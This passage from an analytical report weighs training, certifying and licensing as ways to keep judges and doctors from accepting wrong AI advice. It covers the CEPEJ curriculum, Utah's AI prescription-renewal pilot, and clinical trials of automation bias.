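The *Model Technology Curriculum for Judges* (2026) describes more fully what judges might learn. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted it in June 2026 as a model that national training bodies are free to adapt. Its four programmes are on basic digital skills, data security, AI, and leadership for heads of courts. The AI programme covers how machine learning works, where bias comes from, and how AI affects evidence, legal research and judicial reasoning.

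Some exercises resemble the problems judges face with risk scores. In one, a tool that helps a court with bail decisions recommends detention disproportionately often for certain groups. Participants look for possible sources of the bias and discuss how a judge should review the recommendations. In another, a judge short of time accepts an AI draft after a minimal check, and the final judgment contains a factual error. Participants debate automation bias and write a checklist for responsible use.

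The curriculum includes quizzes, practical exercises and a group project, but no pass mark or certificate. In its most demanding assessments, judges respond to simulated incidents, such as a biased or fabricated AI answer, while their peers and a specialist trainer assess the response. The assessors could learn much about a judge's skill this way, but CEPEJ does not ask anyone to record a result that would decide whether the judge may use a tool.

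CEPEJ also recommends the European Judicial Training Network's practice of asking participants the same multiple-choice questions before and after a course. Some test knowledge, such as when the EU's data protection rules apply, and others collect opinions, such as what participants see as a positive aspect of AI. Trainers can use the answers to improve a course, but the answers are very weak evidence of whether a particular judge can use a tool safely.

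The amount of training varies as much as the assessment. France's judicial school offers 13 days on digital technology, including a study visit abroad. An Italian course on drafting judgments in the context of AI consists of three webinars and one day in person. Either course could satisfy a simple duty to train judges, and so could a much shorter one.

### What medical regulators require

Medical regulators mostly leave the use of AI tools to doctors' professional judgement. A compulsory AI test for Australian doctors was still only under discussion.

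In the EU, a doctor's AI training depends more on her employer than on the body that licenses her. This works less well for doctors who run their own practices, because they have no employer to choose a course for them or check that they have taken it. Such a doctor may be both the deployer and the user of an AI tool, and Article 4 of the AI Act is written mainly for organisations training other people.

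### Why stop at training?

One argument for leaving training to employers is that they can fit it to the job. A radiologist needs to know which scans her software tends to fail on, a judge needs to know the rearrest rate behind a "high risk" label, and a clerk needs to know how a data-entry mistake changes the score. Article 4 encourages this by requiring employers to consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people affected by the system. Tool-specific certificates like those Hashimoto and colleagues suggest could cover the same material, but someone would have to write and maintain a separate exam for each tool.

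Employers can also revise a course quickly. New York calls its policy "interim" and keeps its approved products in an appendix, which it tells staff to check regularly because new tools appear daily. The first list, from October 2025, included two chat tools described as using GPT-4o, which was several generations old by the end of 2026. A court can change its training materials within days of adopting a new tool, whereas an examining body would have to write and test new questions, then decide whether people who passed the old exam need to take the new one.

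The strongest argument is that a duty to train places responsibility on the employer. A hospital chooses the software, sets the radiologist's workload and decides whether she may overrule a result. If it also has a legal duty to train her, it cannot easily blame her for lacking training. This partly answers the worry that a certificate would shift blame onto the individual. Article 26(2) goes further by requiring authority and support as well as training, and a doctor cannot gain authority or support by passing an examination.

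A training requirement also usually leaves people free to use the tool even if they don't learn to use it well, which can prevent more errors than barring them. In the earlier hypothetical, doctors working alone miss 20 tumours in every 100, unskilled users of AI miss 15 and skilled users miss 12. Suppose a course teaches the skill to 80 out of 100 doctors. If all 100 go on using the tool, they miss an average of 12.6 tumours in every 100. If a perfectly accurate exam bars the 20 who did not learn, those doctors return to missing 20, and the average rises to 13.6.

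With these numbers, the examination helps only if it gets at least 13 of the 20 unskilled doctors to study harder and acquire the skill. The result changes if unskilled doctors do worse with AI than without it. If they miss 25 tumours with the tool, training alone gives an average of 14.6 missed tumours, and barring them from using the tool lowers the average to 13.6 even if nobody studies harder.

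### Attendance and competence

The main objection is that attending a course does not prove that someone has learned from it. Under New York's rule, a judge who paid no attention during the course gets the same access as one who mastered it. People also cannot always tell when they have failed to learn, as the physicians' confident wrong answers in the study by Hefter and colleagues suggest, and a course without a test gives them no chance to find out.

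Employers also have an incentive to do the minimum. If their only duty is to "support" AI literacy, hospitals may buy the cheapest course that satisfies an inspector, who could not tell from attendance records whether the course worked. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the EU's new literacy requirements as "softened". The change makes this problem worse because employers no longer have to aim for a sufficient level of literacy.

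Supporters of training duties can reasonably cite Article 26(2) in reply. Once it applies, a hospital that assigns a radiologist to oversee a high-risk system will need some basis for believing she is competent. If a patient is harmed and a regulator asks for that basis, a training attendance list will be weak evidence. Careful hospitals might therefore test their own staff and give more training to those who do badly, even without a national certificate. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 26, which could state what evidence of competence it expects. Without such guidance, a hospital could set an easy quiz, pass everyone and regard the duty as fulfilled.

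## The case for changing or licensing the AI system instead

Certificates and training duties are meant to improve the person who reads the AI system's output. Some critics would rather change the system, or how hospitals and courts have their staff use it. Others want regulators to license the system, much as they license doctors.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known argument against leaving safety to the user. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some ask for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green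 argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption, because people follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He doubts that training or explanations solve the problem.

Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. A court that adopts a weak risk score, or the company that sold it, can answer critics by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision, so nobody has to fix the score. In comments reproduced in Hindi's *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Green added that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

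Green would make the institution responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

The general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. The car buyers in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues had some ability to tell the AI's wrong verdicts from its right ones, though too little to improve on the AI. Green's argument is more persuasive as a demand for proof. It allows for certification if someone has shown that certified users catch errors that other users miss. Without that evidence, a certificate could, as Green fears, reassure the public about a tool that needs replacing.

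### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some changes to a tool need no cooperation from the user. Multnomah County already leaves the violence flag out of its report to judges. A court could also replace the words "high risk" with the recorded rearrest rate, such as "13 in 100," which would leave judges much less to misinterpret.

Over-reliance is harder to prevent through design. One common measure requires users to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the AI in 90, that each case has two possible answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Disagreement will draw the doctor's attention to 26 cases, including 8 of the AI's 10 errors. In the other two, she makes the same mistake as the AI, so nothing warns her.

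She still has to settle the 26 disagreements. She gets 90 answers right if she always defers to the AI, 80 if she always keeps her own answer, and 98 if she settles every disagreement correctly. The design identifies the disagreements, but she has to use her own judgement to get more than 90 right. Real cases would probably be less favourable, because a scan that is hard for the AI is often hard for the doctor too.

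Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others that slow people down, on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Hospitals may meet the same resistance, since the software saves a radiologist little time if she must first read every scan herself.

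### Confidence signals and nudges

A tool can also display a confidence level for each output. This is useful only if the levels are calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 70% are right about 70% of the time. A calibrated tool that gives 800 outputs at 95% confidence and 200 at 70% will make about 40 errors among the 800 and 60 among the 200. A doctor who concentrates on the 200 less certain outputs will therefore see 60% of the errors by checking a fifth of the outputs. But she may stop checking the other 800, which contain the remaining 40 errors.

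If a professional rejects all the doubtful outputs, she corrects at most 60 errors and throws away 140 right answers. To tell which outputs are wrong, she needs information about the case that the AI lacks. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the AI's reliability, but this alone did not make the joint decisions of person and AI more accurate.

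A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option. In a June 2026 trial, 72 physicians who had already had AI training used ChatGPT-5.1 with or without a behavioural nudge. Because all of them were trained, the trial measured what a nudge can add to training. A hospital would need to know this before choosing between a better interface and a harder course.

A nudge can backfire in the same way as general suspicion. For example, a nudge might cut a doctor's acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% but also cut her acceptance of right advice from 90% to 85%. If the tool is right 90% of the time, she would accept 20 fewer wrong answers in every 1,000 cases but reject 45 more right ones.

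### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to let users inspect the AI's reasons and reject an answer that rests on bad ones. In the best-known medical test of this, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

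A standard AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with an explanation, an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The images for these models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have helped the clinicians. But the biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 points without them, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

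Later studies of explanations have also had disappointing results. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw the suspicious region marked on the scan, and others saw comparable images from past cases. When the advice was right, the physicians with marked scans were more accurate, at 92.8% against 85.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Mishra and colleagues likewise found a benefit only when the AI was right. A 2025 trial found that wrong chatbot advice lowered the diagnostic scores of doctors who had completed AI training, so neither explanations nor training is clearly the better remedy.

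On this evidence, explanations mostly make AI advice more persuasive. This is useful when the tool is usually right, but it does not protect patients whose scans the tool misreads.

### Licensing AI as a practitioner

If neither the user nor the interface reliably stops errors, a regulator could demand more of the AI before it reaches a clinic. Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed this in a November 2025 JAMA Internal Medicine article, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they think the current American approval process suits products that do one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. Generative AI does many tasks. In addition, one company may build the underlying model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins, which leaves nobody clearly accountable.

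Their licence copies the stages of a clinician's career:

| Stage | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Accredited degree, national exams and supervised training | Exams on defined competencies, then a supervised pilot in accredited centres |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patient groups and degree of independence | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of independence, with guidance on supervision |
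| Local approval | Hospital credentials the person for particular procedures | Hospital committee checks the system on site and can switch it off |
| Continuing checks | Continuing education and periodic tests | Yearly retesting on updated benchmarks, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | State board can fine, suspend or retrain | Board can impose probation, require a software patch, or suspend or revoke the licence |

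Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal digital licensing board. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could still assess products before sale, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

In JAMA in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a stricter version for systems that act without close supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone,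 and would expire after a year or two.

The exam would exclude few serious products, because leading models have scored higher than the typical human candidate on questions of this kind for several years. A good score is also weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. Someone who passes has usually spent years on wards learning things the exam does not cover, whereas a model may combine an excellent score with mistakes no doctor would make. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the supervised period and later monitoring. Bergman himself stresses local checks. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, an American hospital warning system, as proof that good results from the vendor do not guarantee good results in a particular hospital's patients.

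### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has already let an AI system do part of a doctor's job, though without giving it a licence of this kind. On 6 January 2026, the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose system can renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

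The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to CLEAR's *Utah pilot program for AI prescription refills*, they argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because someone has to consider side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the treatment is working. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspending the pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

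State officials replied the next day that medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The officials also invited the board to discuss Doctronic's monthly reports and said the state could modify or cancel the pilot, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*

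Data from the first five months weakly support the state's side. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with most of its recommendations, and Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". The Utah Department of Commerce's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities.

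The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out, though the state has begun an independent review. Some of the physicians' agreement with the AI may also be automation bias, because they were reviewing a recommendation it had already made. The state could test for this by asking a second group of physicians to decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

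The planned move to less supervision deserves similar caution. According to the JAMA Health Forum commentary, physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The state's page lists the pilot as still in its first phase, in which a clinician must authorise every request, so there is no evidence yet on how the system performs alone.

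The dispute in Utah is partly about who should decide. Under the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, a medical board would help discipline the system, but Utah's board had no say before the launch. Bressman told Penn LDI that states experimenting with licences should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms".

### The American Medical Association's position

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, adopted policies under which AI used in patient care should work under physician oversight and within clinician-led workflows, as JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reported. *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) quotes a resolution that also directed the association to study the "regulation and licensure" of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In August the AMA published a framework in which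 it insisted that doctors remain central to care, as Owens (2026) described in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

By November the American Medical Association had adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, which it announced under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. It still wants the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, and under its October framework, AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*).

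The AMA therefore disagrees with Bressman and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because a limited licence to interpret images under supervision would not make an AI system a physician. It disagrees more with Bergman, who argues that helping existing doctors work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them, and that only systems working with little or no supervision can. The AMA represents the profession those systems would partly replace, which is a reason to examine its arguments closely but not to dismiss them. Green identified the weakest point in the AMA's position, which is that requiring a physician to oversee the AI protects patients only if physicians can do it, and some studies have found that AI alone outperforms doctors who use it.

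### What supporters of certification can reply

Supporters of certification can accept most of the evidence on design and still say that someone must interpret the output. A confidence score of 70% means little to a doctor who doesn't know whether the tool is calibrated for her patients. In the example with 26 disagreements, the whole gain from 90 right answers to 98 depended on the doctor's skill. Explanations failed in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, but this may even support teaching, since the images held a clue that most clinicians did not use. A course could teach them to look for it, although it might not work.

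Supporters of certifying professionals have a stronger reply to licensing. Under the plan by Bressman and colleagues, the supervising clinician and her institution are liable when an AI system has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function. Such a system needs a competent supervisor during and after its pilot, but the plan requires yearly tests of the AI and none of the supervisor. Certifying a surgeon to use that specific tool would fill this gap.

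Licensing would also make such a certificate easier to write. The licence would define which patients and tasks the system is for, and the pilot and yearly retests would produce a list of its known failures. Examiners could use that list to choose which errors to plant in the test. Hospitals could test doctors on the tool with its confidence signals turned on and the requirement that doctors give their own answer first, because a doctor who does well with one interface may do badly with another.

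Certifying users and licensing systems conflict when a system works autonomously. If a licensed system handles routine renewals alone, and its developer is liable for them, there is no user to certify. The state would do more good by checking a random sample of the system's decisions than by spending the same money on examining doctors for that task. But requiring a certified doctor to approve every renewal would remove most of the extra capacity that Bergman wants autonomous systems to provide.

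Certifying staff and licensing tools can also each become an excuse for neglecting the other. A hospital that can point to certified staff has less reason to replace a biased tool, and one that can point to a licensed tool has less reason to train its staff or give them time to check its answers. Green's rule would help because it would make the institution show that the particular combination of tool, workflow and user works before relying on any part of it. This matters even more for risk scores than in medicine, because the licensing proposals are all for clinical AI, and training a judge cannot make a score with a likelihood ratio of 2.4 any better at identifying the few defendants who will be rearrested for violence.

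## Whether training stops doctors accepting wrong AI advice

Training duties and certificates are based on the assumption that teaching doctors about AI makes them less likely to accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. In this trial in Pakistan, which NEJM AI published in 2026, researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice to doctors who had all completed an AI course.

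### A 20-hour course and three planted errors

The 20-hour course covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The entry rules listed in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* also required hands-on practice. These doctors had therefore received more instruction than most of the schemes described earlier would provide.

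In summer 2025, 44 of these doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes, either in person or by video. For each case, they could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation as well as their usual reference sources. Half, chosen at random, got the recommendations as the chatbot had written them. The other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Under the researchers' registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a plausible diagnosis earned one point, and each of the other parts earned one point if partly right or two if completely right. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice a doctor had seen, and the researchers converted the points to percentages.

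| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the altered cases was twice as large, or about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors in the second group probably never read a planted error. The effect on those who did was probably even larger.

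The trial was small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also agrees with most earlier work. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

However, neither outcome measures how often doctors accepted wrong AI advice. A doctor could accept a wrong diagnosis and still earn points for sensible next steps, or reject it and lose points for a mistake of her own.

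### What an untrained group would add

The result shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course and there was no untrained group working on the same cases for comparison.

To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained doctors with right advice, trained doctors with wrong advice, and the same two groups without training. The effect of the course is then a difference between two differences:

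reduction in vulnerability = (untrained score with right advice − untrained score with wrong advice) − (trained score with right advice − trained score with wrong advice)

Qazi and colleagues measured the second bracket, which came to 14 points. The first is unknown, and the same 14 points could mean very different things depending on its value:

| Drop among untrained doctors (hypothetical) | Drop among trained doctors (observed) | What the course did |
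|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 14 points | Halved the vulnerability |
| 14 points | 14 points | Nothing |
| 8 points | 14 points | Made it worse |

The surprising result in the last row may arise because a course persuades doctors to consult a chatbot they would otherwise have ignored, which exposes them to its wrong advice.

The two groups with right advice matter too, because comparing them would show whether training had merely made doctors suspicious of everything.

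Such a trial would have to be much bigger. Judging by the spread of scores in Pakistan, a trial of 88 doctors in four groups of 22 would estimate the effect of training only to within about 8 points either way. That is enough to detect a halving from 28 points to 14, but researchers would need more than 300 doctors to reliably detect a reduction from 20 points to 14.

The trial also lacked a group that worked without AI, which complicates the 14-point figure. The comparison group received good advice on all six cases, while the other doctors received wrong advice on three. Their lower scores could therefore reflect harm from the wrong advice, the loss of good advice, or both. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much the missing advice would have helped. In it, 58 AI-trained doctors completed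 similar cases, some with access to a language model and some without. Access raised their scores by 27.5 points. Losing that benefit on half the cases would lower the average by about 14 points, which is the entire drop that Qazi and colleagues observed.

So in principle, the doctors could have ignored every planted error, worked those cases out for themselves and still scored 14 points lower. The match is partly luck, since the doctors in the earlier trial could use the model freely and may have faced harder cases. Wrong advice can do harm of its own, as it did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, but the Pakistani trial doesn't show how much of the 14-point drop came from doctors being misled and how much from their going without help.

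### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the effect looks like the ordinary influence of wrong information. If so, a colleague's mistaken opinion or an error in a textbook might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial compared right advice with wrong advice, but all of it came from a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether doctors gave the advice extra weight because it came from a machine.

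*Do as AI say* describes a direct test in which physicians diagnosed eight cases with advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy whichever label it carried. One of the researchers' summaries, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, concludes that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice, and mentions that nobody regulates the advice doctors give one another. This supports the reply, although the experiment took place online and its sample leaned towards less experienced doctors.

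*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports similar results from a simulation. Physicians stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones, but let some unsafe ones through. When a colleague supported an unsafe recommendation, a minority of the physicians changed their minds and followed it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%).

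Chanda and colleagues argue that automation bias, in the sense of blanket deference, would push that figure towards zero. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. Still, these physicians were responding to apparent evidence, much as they might have if a colleague had cited the same paper.

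So the reply is probably right that the trial's title claims more than its design can establish. But wrong AI advice is still just as dangerous to patients, and a chatbot may give a doctor far more advice in a day than any colleague does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, also raises the possibility that fluent, confident language makes a chatbot's errors more convincing, but it found no study that tested this directly.

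What a course should teach depends on why doctors accept wrong advice. If they trust machines too much because they are machines, lessons on how language models fail might correct the problem. If they are vulnerable to any plausible wrong suggestion, they may need more practice in testing a diagnosis against the findings, whoever proposes it. AI courses often tell doctors to check the source, but that advice would not have prevented physicians from giving up 15 right answers, because they had already checked the sources and judged that they supported the AI's suggestion.

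### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Doctors might not need a course if they could learn from experience which tools to distrust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians recruited through a survey platform.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

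| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

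In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a false label. In the second, they prescribed a useless drug and thought it worked.

Following the label also limited what physicians could learn. In the first experiment, an average physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with the "high" label and left only three untreated, so she could hardly tell how such patients did without it. She could compare treated patients across the two labels, where about 19 of 27 recovered with the "high" label and 12 of 17 with the other. Those rates are almost the same, but with so few patients, the true rates could still differ by about 25 percentage points. A physician who assumed that someone had already validated the AI had some reason to go on believing it.

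*Doctors vs. Algorithms* accepts part of this objection in its discussion section. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's advice, and deferring to it may have been sensible. But the paper argues that the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have followed the evidence.

The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because the researchers defined effectiveness as recovery with the drug minus recovery without it. When 70% of patients recover untreated, even a drug that cured everyone would score only 30, yet the average ratings were 68 and 47. In both experiments the rating for the "high" group was very close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage and forgotten about the untreated patients, an error similar to the base-rate neglect that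 leads doctors to misread test results. A course on AI might not correct this error, since AI did not cause it.

These experiments lacked a group that saw the same labels without any mention of AI. The team had earlier given the task to ordinary internet users without attributing the labels to AI, and found the same pattern. That fits the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In the first experiment, physicians with favourable attitudes to AI also followed the labels no more than the others did. A lesson that makes doctors more sceptical of AI could therefore leave their decisions unchanged.

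Vinas and colleagues did not test training or ask whether the physicians had received any. They suggest that doctors with a background in clinical research might do better, since they are used to testing a hypothesis against outcomes. The experiments make it doubtful that doctors will discover a faulty tool simply by using it, even when they learn every patient's outcome immediately, which is faster and more complete than most real feedback.

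### How far expertise protects

Medical expertise comes from long training, so differences between junior and senior doctors are a rough guide to what skill can achieve. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest such difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

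Pesapane and colleagues reported a smaller difference in European Radiology in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers made 30% of the AI's ratings wrong but plausible by shifting them one category, and did not tell the radiologists.

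When the AI's rating came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases, an over-reliance rate of 36%. When they read the scan before seeing the rating, they then wrongly revised their answer in 61 of 180 cases, or 34%. Committing to an answer beforehand therefore gave them very little protection. By contrast, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians largely withstood wrong AI advice, but deferred to it noticeably more when they saw it before forming their own view.

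With heatmaps, both error rates in the mammogram study fell to about 17% or 18%, a much better result for explanations than Jabbour and colleagues obtained. But the heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had already read the same scans twice, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement.

The least experienced readers followed the altered rating in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. With only two radiologists at each level, one unusual reader could have produced that gap. Half the scans showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a working product would be, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary screening.

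According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers concluded that a safer workflow may need structured training on common AI failure modes and teaching based on cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree, starting early in a radiologist's career. The proposal is reasonable, but the study did not train anybody. The intensive-care researchers suggest that a short briefing could have stopped colleagues from talking physicians into following unsafe advice, and *Do as AI say* recommends practice on test cases that show a system's strengths and weaknesses. Those two studies did not test their recommendations either.

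Experience with AI, as opposed to medicine, may also help. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which the tool withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong. This reduced the damage from bad advice, but clinicians became more likely to leave patients untreated when the tool gave no answer. Only clinicians who were new to AI showed this increase. Perhaps experienced users knew that a missing prediction did not mean the patient was well. But experience was not assigned at random, and clinicians who had sought out AI may have differed in other ways.

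### Students after an introductory lecture

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, and soon afterwards a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced them.

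Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. On balance the chatbot helped, mostly among students who had done badly at first. This pattern arises partly because a student who starts with a perfect ranking cannot improve.

Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They knew that it had changed their minds but apparently could not tell whether the change was for the better. If doctors are in the same position, their own reports that they use AI critically are poor evidence that they do.

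Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework on AI's limits with practice cases and teacher-led discussion. Their study cannot show whether the lecture helped, because every student heard it. It also tested only students, on a single case, and practising doctors have more knowledge to help them resist a bad suggestion.

### Trials that come close to the missing comparison

No trial seems to have randomly assigned doctors to receive AI training or not and then measured how often each group accepted wrong advice. The nudge trial described earlier, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, enrolled only AI-trained physicians, as did both Pakistani trials above.

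The nearest randomised study, from China, is *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 192 doctors to a five-minute lesson on either using ChatGPT or searching the medical literature. All of them took a test on childhood asthma before and after the lesson. On the second test, those taught to use ChatGPT could use it, while the others searched the internet, and both groups had the national guideline. The ChatGPT group averaged 72 out of 100 and the other group 50.

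The difference was large, but the five minutes of teaching probably explain little of it. One group had ChatGPT during the test and the other did not, so the trial measured the combined effect of the lesson and the tool. The researchers also planted no errors, so a doctor who copied every answer from ChatGPT would have scored well if most of the answers were right.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit when American physicians could consult a language model, whereas the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points. Training may explain part of that difference, but nobody can say how much, because the trials also differed in their doctors, their cases and how well the doctors did without help. Even if training explained all of it, the result would show that trained doctors make better use of good advice,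 which is a different skill from spotting bad advice.

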